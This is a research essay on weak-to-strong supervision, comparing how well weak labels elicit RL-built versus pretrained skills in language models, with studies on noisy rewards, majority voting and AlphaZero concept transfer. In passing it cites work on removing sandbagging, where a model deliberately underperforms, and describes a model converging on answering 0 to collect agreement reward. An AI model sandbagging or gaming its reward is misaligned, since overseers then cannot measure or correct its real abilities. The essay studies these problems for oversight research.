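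Much of this disagreement comes from differences in the kind of label error. Plesner and colleagues flipped rewards at random, so no particular wrong answer earned a reward consistently. Zhu and Kang's wrong labels were answers that the base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, had produced. The student reproduced these easily and earned an average reward 149% higher than on correctly labelled data. Zhu and Kang describe this as a confirmation bias loop, in which training keeps rewarding the mistakes the model already tends to make. Gupta and Joshi also attribute the disagreement to the kind of error.

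A real weak supervisor's errors are unlikely to be random. According to Gupta and Joshi's review, when Plesner and colleagues used a four-billion-parameter model as the checker instead of flipping rewards, the best score was 0.704, compared with 0.871 for a 30-billion-parameter checker. The review also cites work by Yan and colleagues in which judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made the student worse, while judges at 92% or above improved it. A judge with 81% accuracy would usually have a J well above zero, so the threshold at zero alone does not explain why the student got worse.

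Different baselines help explain why Rahman and colleagues were more optimistic than Zhu and Kang. Rahman and colleagues counted a student as tolerant if it still improved on its starting point, while Zhu and Kang measured how far it fell short of training on clean labels. A student can improve on its starting point and still fall short of clean-label training. Even with every label wrong, Zhu and Kang's student did slightly better than the base model on single attempts, though worse when it had several. The kind of error can't explain the difference in optimism, since both studies used the student's own wrong answers.

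Improvement over the starting point is also only weak evidence that the student learned from the labels. In Zhu and Kang's experiment, training on wrong labels did no better than rewarding any answer in the required format. Shao and colleagues (2025) had earlier raised the MATH-500 score of the same model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by 21.4 points with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct ones. Llama models gained little or got worse. Some of Qwen's advantage could come from having memorized the problems. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B can reconstruct the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Comparing weak rewards across skills therefore requires one run with random rewards and another that rewards only the format.

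Zhu and Kang checked that their wrong labels were wrong. They began with a published set of supposedly incorrect answers and found that 16.4% were correct, either because a problem had several valid answers or because the checking software failed to recognize an equivalent form. They removed these before training. Rahman and colleagues describe no such check. If the same share of their wrong labels were correct, a nominal 70% corruption rate would be about 59%.

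Zhu and Kang also tested the effect of human errors. They took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning plain-language questions into database queries, and found mistakes in 62% of them. Models trained on the corrected examples scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher than those trained on the originals. The base models had 32 to 685 billion parameters, so the errors hurt large models too. This test is more informative about weak-to-strong generalization than tests with randomly flipped labels, because human errors tend to cluster on ambiguous or difficult questions.

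### Rewards from the student's own answers

Some methods use no supervisor. In majority voting, the student answers each question many times and is rewarded for answers that match its most common one. Self-certainty rewards the student for being confident. *You Need Reasoning to Learn Reasoning* (Roy, Hajimirsadeghi and colleagues, 2025) tried both methods on Qwen2.5 base models of four sizes. The table gives MATH-500 scores in per cent for majority voting, with the share of gain.

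| Student's parameters | Untuned baseline | Majority voting | Correct labels | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 23.4 | 0.0 | 33.8 | −2.25 |
| 1.5 billion | 3.8 | 53.6 | 57.4 | 0.93 |
| 3 billion | 54.2 | 63.8 | 64.4 | 0.94 |
| 7 billion | 58.2 | 73.6 | 73.8 | 0.99 |

The largest student gained almost as much from its own votes as from correct labels, while the smallest student's score collapsed. Using self-certainty as the reward also lowered the smallest student's score, to 20.8%. Early in training, that student got many problems wrong on every attempt, so the majority answer was wrong and training reinforced it. The 1.5-billion-parameter student started even lower, at 3.8% on MATH-500, but recovered nearly all of the gain. Its low starting score probably reflects trouble with the answer format more than a lack of skill, because it scored 55.3% on the easier GSM8K problems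 before training.

Majority voting can provide a useful reward even when most of the majority answers are wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start, but 92% of the rewards were correct. The wrong answers were so scattered that few attempts matched an incorrect majority answer, so most attempts rightly got no reward. This protection disappears once the student's answers converge. Rahman and colleagues found that one Qwen model, after long training on science questions, gave 0 as its final answer to unrelated problems. In one case its reasoning reached the correct answer, 68.4 grams, but it answered 0 and earned the full reward for agreement.

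*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) proposes using the number of steps before such a collapse to measure what the model knew at the start. An experimenter could use this measure to check whether two students are equally well prepared before giving them weak labels.

Better training can help weak students. Roy and colleagues started with easy problems, added generated ones of known difficulty, and ignored any problem on which no two attempts agreed. The smallest student then reached 32.8% on MATH-500, close to the 33.8% it reached with correct labels. Yang, Zhu and colleagues used the student's answers more selectively, replacing a label with the majority answer only when that answer was stable and becoming more common. With half of the labels wrong and inactive, this raised a four-billion-parameter student's average on six mathematics tests from 36.1%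 to 44.9%. Both methods still need the student to find correct answers before it settles on wrong ones, which is harder when it hasn't yet learned the skill.

A student that can gain 15 points by training on its own majority votes might gain as much alongside a weak supervisor that contributes nothing. Any test of weak rewards should therefore also train a copy of the student on majority votes alone, and credit the supervisor only with any gain beyond that copy's.

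## Weak labels for a model that already has the RL-built skill

The elicitation design comes closest to supervising a superhuman model, but no published experiment appears to have used it to compare how well weak labels recover an RL-built skill and a pretrained one.

The transfer experiments by Yu and colleagues and Feng and colleagues are closely related, but neither compared students by whether their skill came from RL or pretraining. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*, presented at ICML in 2026, reports that weak supervision recovered most of the performance of a deliberately underperforming model under the conditions it describes.

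No direct test exists, so the best evidence comes from experiments that trained or examined reasoning models for other purposes. They suggest that weak labels could recover less of an RL-built skill than of a pretrained one, because fine-tuning may weaken the model's tendency to reason, or because the skill may not extend to judging or to new tasks.

### Overwriting the habit of reasoning

Models trained with RL on hard problems usually write a long reasoning trace before they answer. Weak labels are often just short answers, and fine-tuning on them can teach a model to skip the trace, even when every label is correct.

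In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Olmo-3-7B-Think, a reasoning model, on medical questions with answers but no reasoning. The model's accuracy fell from 31.2% to 23.5%, and its average response shrank from 4,612 tokens to 3,273.

Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, tracked this process in four models with seven or eight billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on chemistry questions whose answers included an explanation but no separate reasoning trace. On new chemistry questions, Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B stopped producing usable traces altogether, yet their accuracy kept rising, to between 50% and 57%, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the change.

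The damage was easier to see on GSM8K, which was not part of the fine-tuning. Qwen3-8B wrote a complete trace for only 60% of its problems, and its overall accuracy fell to 80%. It was right 98% of the time when it wrote a complete trace, so it must have solved only about half of the rest. The model evidently still had the skill but used it less often, although it may also have skipped the trace more often on harder problems.

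A lost habit should be easier to restore than a lost skill, and fairly simple changes to the training helped. Twist and colleagues left the empty reasoning section out of the training objective, so that training no longer rewarded the model for leaving it blank. Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B then kept writing complete traces for most GSM8K problems. Olmo-3-7B did so for only 69%, and for just 22% when trained on traces written by GPT-5-mini. Formatting also mattered. Llama-R1-8B kept all its GSM8K traces when the training examples contained an empty reasoning section, but only 58% when they had no reasoning section.

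Shenfeld and colleagues avoided the problem by putting an example answer in the model's prompt instead of training on it directly. This let the model respond in its own reasoning style, and they then trained it to respond the same way without the example. Olmo's accuracy rose to 43.7%, and its responses stayed almost as long as before. The same method could use a weak label as the example, letting the strong model reason about the label instead of copying it. Shenfeld and colleagues left the question of how to learn from flawed examples to future work.

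This evidence is indirect, because the labels did not come from a weak supervisor and most of the models had not learned to reason through their own RL. Llama-R1-8B and Nemotron-7B learned from written reasoning traces, and Yu and colleagues note that Qwen3-8B was distilled from a larger model. Feng and colleagues report the nearest result with a weak supervisor: R1-Distill-7B scored slightly below its weaker supervisor after imitating it directly. Its PGR would be negative for any ceiling above the supervisor's score.

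Weak labels might do less damage as rewards in RL, because the model still does its own reasoning. Molavi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Select, Not Relearn*, trained instruction-following Llama models on five tasks, using correct answers. The eight-billion-parameter model averaged 79.7% after RL and 72.7% after fine-tuning, a difference they attribute to the fine-tuned model imitating short answers. The one-billion-parameter model did much worse after RL than after fine-tuning (32.6% against 49.2%), probably because it rarely produced correct reasoning for RL to reinforce.

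RL can also repair some of the damage from fine-tuning. In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on reasoning data and tracked its average score on six benchmarks outside the training area. The average peaked at 55.3% early on and fell to 51.1% by the end of fine-tuning. RL on mathematics then raised it to 54.6%. In a separate card-game experiment, RL helped only when the model already earned a reward on roughly 40% to 80% of its attempts. Fine-tuning came before RL in both cases, so neither result shows how much of an RL-built skill later fine-tuning would erase.

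Overwriting also distorts the measurement of recovery, because the model that sets the strong ceiling can lose its reasoning habit too. In the medical experiment, ordinary fine-tuning would have set a ceiling of 23.5%, below the model's untuned score of 31.2%. If a supervisor that scores 15% trained a student that ends at 23%, the PGR would be 0.94 and the share of gain just over 1, even though training had lowered the student's score by about eight points. A better ceiling is the highest score that any training method reaches with correct labels, which was 43.7% in that experiment.

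### Solving without judging

Weak labels are often judgements, such as whether a solution is correct or which of two responses is better. Reward modelling is one such task, and the original weak-to-strong students recovered little on it. Outcome-based RL rewards a model for producing correct answers, but this doesn't necessarily teach it to recognize them.

In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with three Qwen2.5 models. They trained one copy of each with RL to solve mathematics problems and another to judge whether its own solutions were correct. They then asked every model to judge solutions written by a different model. The table gives judging accuracy as a percentage.

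| Model's parameters | Before RL | After RL on solving | After RL on judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| 3 billion | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| 7 billion | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

RL on solving barely improved the smallest model's judging and made the middle model's judging worse. It improved the largest model's judging almost as much as RL on judging did. The gap between the two kinds of training may close as models grow, but three models from one family are too few to establish a trend.

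Learning carried over much better from judging to solving. Across six mathematics benchmarks, the models trained only to judge averaged 21.7%, 29.5% and 38.4%, compared with 20.2%, 28.5% and 38.9% for those trained to solve. This is encouraging for weak supervision, because people may be able to judge solutions that they couldn't write. But the labels in this experiment were correct, and nobody knows how much of the benefit would remain if a weak supervisor made mistakes in the labels.

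*Trust, But Verify* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports an even larger gap. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained only to solve problems judged its own answers correctly 26.8% of the time, against 74.5% for a model trained to both solve problems and judge its answers. Some of that gap may come from the scoring system. The model had to choose among three scores, including one for answers in the wrong format, and without practice it could fail at this even if it could spot mathematical errors.

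A model's internal activity may also contain information about correctness that its stated judgements don't reflect. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict from a reasoning model's internal activity whether its answer was right. On AIME problems, the probe for a 32-billion-parameter model reached an ROC-AUC above 0.9, meaning it would rank a random correct answer above a random wrong one more than 90% of the time.

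These probes learned from correct labels. Training them on weak labels instead, as Burns and colleagues did with the DINO image networks, would take little compute and would test whether weak supervision can elicit judgement from an RL-trained model. It would also avoid overwriting, because the model's own weights would stay fixed. It probably wouldn't make the model better at solving problems, though. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) also reports that a simple probe can detect correctness, but that pushing the model's internal activity in the corresponding direction did not consistently improve its reasoning, even when the researchers had optimized the direction to make correct final answers more likely.

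The gap between solving and judging also affects the choice of ceiling. If researchers used the judging-trained version of the smallest model as the ceiling for its solving-trained version, most of the performance difference between them would come from a skill the student had never learned, so a low PGR would be weak evidence about elicitation.

### Skills tied to the training tasks

An elicitation experiment on a new task also depends on the RL-built skill carrying over to that task. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 RL-trained models with their starting models on 16 benchmarks in mathematics, programming and knowledge-heavy subjects such as law, finance and medicine. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 points in the areas a model's RL data covered and fell by 3.19 points elsewhere. Individual models varied widely. One trained on mathematics gained 5.1 points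 in mathematics and 1.7 in other areas, while one trained on programming gained 30.1 points in programming and lost 23.3 in other areas.

The 18 models came from developers who had used different data and methods, so Hu and colleagues also trained three copies of one 1.5-billion-parameter model, each on 40,000 problems from a single area. RL on mathematics helped with programming and vice versa, but neither helped with the knowledge-heavy subjects. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the kind of reasoning involved, since mathematics and programming both proceed by fixed logical steps, while a legal question may require weighing conflicting evidence. But RL on the knowledge-heavy subjects did help with mathematics and programming.

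Suppose RL has taught a model to solve hard mathematics problems, and people then give it weak labels for legal arguments. If none of the mathematical skill helps with law, the labels have nothing to elicit, however accurate they are.

In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found that RL gains carried over more broadly. They trained two copies of each base model on identical data, one with RL and the other with supervised fine-tuning, and tested them on five benchmarks outside mathematics. RL raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score on all five. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the score rose from 78.5% to 89.5% with RL but fell to 51.8% with supervised fine-tuning.

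The largest gain, from 20.1% to 50.5% on CommonsenseQA, is less impressive than it looks because the questions have five options and the base model started at the level of guessing. Another base model in the study, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 77.6% before RL and 76.1% after it. The smaller model may well have known many of the answers already and learned mainly how to present them. On HeadQA, a set of healthcare exam questions, RL added only 1.0 and 2.4 points to the two models' scores, close to the gains Hu and colleagues found for knowledge-heavy subjects.

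Shi and colleagues then looked for the internal changes behind these gains. They used a sparse crosscoder, a network that translates the internal activity of two models into one shared list of features, or recurring patterns. For each feature, they calculated

specificity = weight in trained model / (weight in base model + weight in trained model)

A value of 0.5 means the feature matters equally in both models, and 1 means only the trained model has it. Most features scored close to 0.5 after either kind of training. Fine-tuning quickly added many specialized features, while RL made smaller changes that continued throughout training.

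To find the features responsible for the broader gains, Shi and colleagues selected questions that the RL model answered correctly and the base model got wrong. They kept only the features that were more active in the RL model on these questions in every task. Disabling these features made the RL model significantly worse, and amplifying them in the base model improved its performance, even on tasks not used to select them.

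This somewhat supports the optimistic reading. If RL mostly strengthens features that the model acquired in pretraining, weak labels may be able to reach them too. But the selection kept only features that mattered in every task, so it would have discarded any that RL had built for one kind of problem. One wrong answer was also enough to count a question as one the base model couldn't solve. That standard is much looser than 256 failed attempts, so many of the skills involved may have come from pretraining.

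Experimenters can check for transfer before collecting any weak labels by training the base model and its RL version on correct labels for the new task, using a method that preserves the reasoning habit. If the RL version scores no higher than the base model, its RL contributed nothing useful to that task, and they need to choose a different task.

### AlphaZero's chess concepts

Language models learn from human text before RL, so it is hard to find a skill they learned without human examples. AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, is a much clearer case because it learned only from games against itself, and it reached a superhuman level.

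Even so, AlphaZero arrived at many ideas that people also have. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could accurately predict many human chess concepts from the network's internal activity. This counts against the assumption that RL without human examples leads mainly to ideas people would not recognize. Whether people can access the knowledge AlphaZero has beyond their own is a harder question.

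Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to extract some of that knowledge and teach it to grandmasters. AlphaZero chooses moves by searching through possible continuations, and they used this search to find concepts without human labels.

1. They took a chess position and paired the continuation that AlphaZero preferred with a worse one from the same search.
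2. They looked for a direction in the network's internal activity that was at least as strong at every step of the preferred continuation as in the worse one.
3. They kept directions that contained information present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human games.
4. They showed examples of each concept to another AI system and kept the concepts that helped it choose AlphaZero's moves.
5. They found positions that illustrated each remaining concept and turned them into puzzles.

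The second step is an optimization problem:

minimize ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step

Here v is the direction that represents the concept, and z⁺ and z⁻ are the network's activity in the preferred and worse continuations. Minimizing ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values in v, favours a direction that involves only a small part of the network.

Four grandmasters, three of them rated between 2700 and 2800, took part in the teaching experiment. They first solved puzzles for three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of puzzles:

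| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

All four improved, and their combined score rose from 25% to 46%. But the numbers are small, and the fourth player solved only one more puzzle. The puzzles also varied in difficulty, and every player studied AlphaZero's solutions, so there was no comparison group to show how much of the gain came from practice alone. The later journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), says more cautiously that the results suggest an improvement.

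The grandmasters' comments make the result more convincing. One concept involved gaining space on both sides of the board, even at some apparent risk to the king. One grandmaster initially missed all four of its puzzles, then found AlphaZero's move in two of the four new ones. The same grandmaster described one of the earlier plans as "not natural". Other concepts were harder to learn. On one, a player found the right move before the lesson but missed a similar one afterwards.

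The study is good evidence that people can learn some of the knowledge a system has gained without human examples. But the grandmasters were the students, and AlphaZero's own evaluations, rather than weak labels, determined which continuation was better and which answers were correct. The teachability filter also removed concepts that another AI system could not learn from examples, so the study doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people can learn.

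Schut and colleagues used human labels to check their method on familiar concepts. For simple ones, such as which pieces were on the board, ten labelled positions were often enough to find the right direction. But those labels were correct, and nobody could have labelled positions for the new concepts before the researchers found them. A weak-to-strong version of the experiment would train AlphaZero's network on a weaker player's evaluations, then test it on positions where those evaluations and AlphaZero's concepts favour different moves.

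## Which result would favour the pessimistic reading

Some results from an experiment with the elicitation design would be less informative than they look. Setting out the pessimistic argument in full helps identify which results matter. The argument expands on the worry about pretraining leakage and has three premises.

1. Weak labels recover a skill only to the extent that it is salient to the student, meaning that the student readily represents and uses it with little or no instruction.
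2. Pretraining on human text makes skills salient in a way that RL does not.
3. Superhuman skills will come mainly from RL.

On the pessimistic reading, weak supervision will fail on superhuman skills. The premises all have some support, but optimists have a serious reply to each one.

### Salience and recovery

Some of the best evidence that recovery depends on salience comes from a method with no supervisor. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had pretrained models label data themselves, by searching for the set of labels with the highest score:

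score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

Here α sets the balance between the two terms. The first term is mutual predictability. For each example, the researchers show the model all the other labelled examples and record the log-probability it gives to the missing label, then add up these log-probabilities. The total is high when the labels follow a single concept that the model has already learned. The second term penalizes contradictions, such as marking two different answers to one problem as correct. Without it, the search could give every example the same label.

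Models fine-tuned on these labels did almost as well as models fine-tuned on correct ones. They scored 77.0% against 78.1% at judging solutions to GSM8K problems, and 90.9% against 92.0% at judging whether answers to general questions were true.

Two further tests had very different results. In one, the researchers imagined a user who prefers poems about the sun. They generated pairs of poems in which one mentioned the sun and the other didn't, and told the model only to judge which was better. It did no better than guessing. In the other test, the model had to decide which of two blog posts a man had written. People were right about 60% of the time. The model was right about 80% of the time with its own labels, the same as with true labels.

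This contrast fits the premise, since the model surpassed people where the concept was salient to it and failed where it was not. But the poem test is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model had no information about the user's preference. A weak supervisor that picked the sun poem 70% of the time would have provided that information, and "mentions the sun" is an easy rule to learn. The test therefore shows that salience matters when there are no labels, but not how much it matters when the labels are poor.

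The blog test better supports the optimistic reading, because the model was better than people at the task and still needed no supervision. However, it had learned the skill from human text, without RL. With human labels in the prompt instead, the model fell well short of 80%, but those labels were right only 53.8% of the time, barely better than chance.

Canavan and colleagues studied what happens when something else is more salient than the truth. They paired a correct and an incorrect solution to each GSM8K problem and made one, chosen at random, stand out. When the prompt said that a character agreed with one solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Most lost less than 5 points when one solution had extra punctuation, and less than 2 when one was in a different tense.

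Another task was to label the factual accuracy of statements by politicians and other public figures. Nearly every method gave labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth. Combinations of many probes were the exception, but no technique did well reliably. This is worrying for human supervision, because "a person would agree with this" could easily be more salient in a strong model than "this is true".

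These results don't establish the premise on their own. Canavan and colleagues did not measure salience separately. They inferred that agreement was the most salient feature because it did the most damage, so the explanation is circular. They also tested only prompts and probes, not fine-tuning a student on a weak supervisor's labels.

The checkpoint study by Yao and colleagues, from May 2026, does both. They used 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B as students, with one-billion-parameter models from the same families as supervisors. The task was to predict which of two responses was more helpful or more harmless. Students from roughly the first 15 Pythia checkpoints failed to beat their supervisor. Performance then rose as pretraining continued and eventually levelled off. They also measured how well a linear probe could read the concept from each checkpoint, a reasonable measure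 of salience. For Pythia on harmlessness, probe accuracy accounted for about 90% of the variation in the students' results.

That figure probably overstates the connection. The students were frozen models with a single trained linear layer on top, so both measurements depend on what a linear classifier can extract from the same network. A student that could change all its weights might depend less on salience.

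Yao and colleagues also give a mathematical model, which supports the optimistic reading more than its emphasis on pretraining suggests. In the model, a student that starts from random weights can't learn a hard concept even from correct labels. A student surpasses its supervisor only if it starts close enough to the right answer and the supervisor's bias is small enough. In simulations, students with a starting alignment of 0.1 never beat the supervisor, while those with 0.7 or more did so quickly. The model assumes that pretraining provides this good start, but RL could do so just as well if it brought the student equally close to the right answer.

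On this account, a pessimist should predict a low PGR only for skills that are salient enough to elicit with correct labels but not with weak ones. If a skill has no salience at all, training on correct labels fails too, so the strong ceiling is low and there is no gap to recover.

### What RL does to salience

An optimist can answer the second premise by arguing that RL should make a skill more salient. Training repeatedly rewards the model for using the skill, so using it may become the default.

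In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) made the base model Olmo-3-7B begin every response with the same two tokens (a full stop with two line breaks, then the word "Okay"). This alone raised its score on MATH-500 from 42% to 78%, slightly above the 75% of a version trained with RL. When they trained the base model with RL themselves, the probability of that opening rose from 0.14 to 0.65. The model's predictions before and after this training differed most at the first two tokens and were similar after that, so RL had mostly made the model more likely to start reasoning.

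The researchers found the opening without using any correct answers, so a skill this salient needs almost no supervision to elicit. They collected 20 openings that the base model was already likely to produce, used each one to sample 16 solutions to each of 30 problems, and chose the opening whose answers agreed with each other most.

But the same result shows that the base model could already do most of the reasoning, so the experiment provides little evidence about skills learned through RL. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) similarly concludes that RL mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning mechanisms it already has.

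On harder problems, a better opening explains only part of the gain from RL. In the AIME experiment by Zhang and colleagues, using the RL model's later tokens added 5.2 percentage points of accuracy beyond the effect of the opening word, or 56% of the gain from RL. Using the base model's top-ranked token wherever the two models differed gave only 1.5 of those points. RL had changed how the model solved these problems as well as how it began, and the study did not test how easily weak labels could bring out that change.

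AlphaZero is a more direct counterexample to the premise. According to *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, many human chess concepts became readable from the network around the time its knowledge of openings grew rapidly. Yao and colleagues saw a similar pattern during pretraining on text. RL can evidently make human concepts easy to read from a network, though we can't infer from this whether the same is true of concepts that people lack.

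The two sides may also mean different things by "salience", which covers both how readily a model uses a skill and how readily it represents the concept behind it. If a model reasons by default when it sees a mathematics problem, one use of its skill is salient. Human supervisors might want another use, such as judging someone else's proof, and in small models RL on solving problems did little to improve judging. So the pessimist's premise could be false for the tasks a model was trained on but true for new ones.

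The matched design could test this. Before giving any weak labels, the experimenter would train probes for the target concept on both copies of the model. If the probes were equally accurate on both, RL would not have made the concept harder to read. If weak labels then recovered less from the RL copy, this kind of salience would not explain the difference.

### Where superhuman skills will come from

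Recent progress gives the third premise some support. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of AI capabilities began to grow about 90% faster in April 2024. Progress on a benchmark from the evaluation group METR, which measures the length of tasks models can complete, sped up by 40% that October. Both changes roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater focus on RL. AlphaZero had already shown that a system can become superhuman through RL alone.

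The timing doesn't show that RL caused the acceleration, and the acceleration may not extend to all tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* cautions that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to verify, and says that benchmarks outside programming and mathematics are needed. Pretraining can also produce superhuman skills, as the blog test shows.

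The line between skills from pretraining and skills from RL is also becoming less clear. Olmo's training data included machine-written reasoning traces before any RL, and 83% of these began with "Okay". Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a sample of that data and retrained the model. When its responses started with "Chicken", the retrained model scored 37.2% on MATH-500, compared with 2.4% for the same opening when the data was unchanged. The model had learned from this text which words lead into reasoning. If developers train new models on traces written by models that had RL, a skill that one model learned through RL could be a pretrained skill in the next.

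A stronger objection is that outcome-based RL needs answers that somebody can check. Where people can check the answers, they don't need weak supervision, so the problem wouldn't arise for the skills that RL builds.

The pessimist can answer that models will also use their skills where people can't check the results. A model may learn to program from problems with automatic tests, then write software whose safety no test covers. Its skill would come from RL, but people would still have to supervise how it used that skill. I think this answer succeeds, but it narrows the argument to whether weak labels can bring out an RL-built skill for a new purpose.

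### From lower recovery to failure

Even if all three premises are true, they only show that weak labels will recover less of a skill learned through RL than of one learned in pretraining. To conclude that weak supervision will fail, the pessimist also has to assume that better methods can't recover the rest.

There are good reasons to doubt this. One is that salience isn't fixed. In the original OpenAI experiments, linear probes trained on correct labels averaged 72% accuracy on a set of language tasks, and full fine-tuning on correct labels averaged 82%. Fine-tuning the model on weak labels before training the probe on correct ones raised the probe's accuracy to 78%. The weak labels, despite their errors, had made the true concept easier to read from the network.

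*A transfer learning framework for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2025) proves that simple fine-tuning on weak labels has fundamental limits in its setting, and that refining the labels overcomes them. The proof concerns latent knowledge in pretrained models, so it would apply to a skill learned through RL only if the model held that skill in a similar form. Anthropic's automated researchers also greatly raised the performance gap recovered (PGR) without changing the supervisor.

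The supervisors can improve too. The grandmasters who worked with Schut and colleagues learned some of AlphaZero's ideas, and people who understand a concept can label it more accurately. But the researchers showed the grandmasters parts of AlphaZero's search, so they could see which continuations it had searched. Users of a language model may not get similar help.

Anthropic's trial on Claude Sonnet 4, where the base model's own preferences were too weak a signal, is the best evidence for the pessimistic reading. But the team asked the model only for a one-token choice between A and B, without letting it reason first. Wen, Ankner and colleagues had more success with the same model. They trained a reward model on labels from the pretrained version of Claude Sonnet 4, then used that reward model to train an assistant. On average, the assistant matched one trained with high-quality human labels,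 although it did worse on mathematics and code. So a weak signal may reflect how researchers questioned the model more than what it knew.

A more defensible conclusion is that weak supervision will recover less of a skill learned through RL than of one learned in pretraining, given the same effort and label quality. Unlike a general prediction of failure, this conclusion can be tested in an experiment.

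### What each result would mean

The table gives the possible results of an elicitation experiment that compares an RL-built skill with a pretrained one.

| Recovery of the RL-built skill | Reading it favours | Main rival explanation | Control that removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly lower | Pessimistic | Fine-tuning overwrote the reasoning habit, or the supervisor was less accurate on this skill | A training method that preserves reasoning, and supervisors with matched accuracy and types of error |
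| Equal | Optimistic | The base model already had the skill | An invented task that the base model fails in at least 256 attempts per problem |
| Higher | Optimistic | The student already used the skill by default, so the labels did little | Share of gain from the untuned baseline, and a run with random labels |
| Low, as is recovery of the pretrained skill | Neither | The labels or the method were too poor to recover anything | A pretrained skill that the same method is known to recover |

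**Clearly lower recovery** of skills learned through reinforcement learning would favour the pessimistic reading, but the difference has to be large to be clear. Suppose the student scores 65% on 500 problems, and the supervisor and the ceiling are 30 points apart. The standard error of the student's score is about 2.1 points, or 0.07 in PGR. The standard error of the difference between two such PGRs is about 0.10, and errors in the other scores and variation between training runs would add to it. A difference of 0.3 would be convincing, but a difference of 0.1 could easily be chance.

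The student's mistakes can help explain a low score. On the pessimistic reading, the student has learned something like "what the supervisor would say", so it should repeat the supervisor's errors and do well where the supervisor was right. A student that has stopped reasoning because training overwrote the skill should instead fail even on problems that the supervisor solved. If the student's accuracy on those problems is lower after training than before, overwriting is the more likely cause. The length of the student's reasoning traces provides a second check.

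Equal recovery favours the optimistic reading only if the base model lacked the skill trained with reinforcement learning, since both readings predict about equal recovery for two pretrained skills.

Even then, a pessimist can reply that the skill was salient because it rests on an idea familiar from human text, and the pass@k test can't rule this out. Answering this objection would require a concept that people don't have. The concepts that Schut and colleagues found in AlphaZero are the best candidates so far, because the researchers selected them for information that was missing from human games.

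Higher recovery for RL-trained skills would surprise a pessimist most, but we should expect it if RL makes a skill the default. It could also easily arise by accident if the RL-trained student already scores well on the test before seeing any weak labels. The share of gain would reveal this. A run with random labels would show whether training had only prompted the model to reason or to use the right answer format. If random labels worked as well as weak ones, the improvement could not be attributed to the supervisor.

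Low recovery of both skills is not evidence about the difference between RL and pretraining, though it may seem to support pessimism about weak supervision in general. The usual remedy is to add a positive control, which is a pretrained skill on which the same method has worked before with a supervisor of similar accuracy. If recovery of that skill is also poor, the set-up is probably at fault. If it recovers well, the original pretrained skill was a bad choice for comparison.

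In the substitution design, high recovery may only show that the skill was pretrained. Rahman and colleagues' results make this a serious possibility, because their students tolerated wrong labels best in subjects well covered in pretraining. High recovery on a task that the base model failed in 256 attempts per problem would be much more interesting, though it would still be evidence about building a skill rather than eliciting one.

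### How much one result should change the odds

Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how far a single experiment should move somebody's opinion. The numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose a reader starts out thinking that the two readings are equally likely, and then learns that a well-controlled elicitation experiment found clearly lower recovery for the RL-built skill. The reader thinks this result had a 70% chance of occurring if the pessimistic reading is right and a 20% chance if the optimistic reading is right. Then

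probability of the pessimistic reading = (0.7 × 0.5) / (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.35 / 0.45 ≈ 78%

Even if the pessimistic reading is right, an experiment might not show the result that favours it, for instance because the task rests on an idea already familiar to the model. Chance or an unnoticed difference between the skills could also produce that result when the reading is wrong.

Now suppose that the researchers fine-tuned the student on short answers and never checked whether it still reasoned. An optimist would expect overwriting to lower recovery of the RL-built skill in that case too, so the second likelihood might rise to 50%:

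probability of the pessimistic reading = (0.7 × 0.5) / (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.35 / 0.60 ≈ 58%

Even if both experiments measured the same difference, the second should hardly change the reader's mind. Overwriting would also make the result somewhat more likely on the pessimistic reading, but raising the first likelihood to 0.8 to account for this gives 62%, still well below 78%.

A second well-controlled experiment, on a different model and task, would raise the 78% to about 92% if it found the same thing. Repeating the uncontrolled experiment would add much less, because the confound, overwriting, could produce the same result every time.

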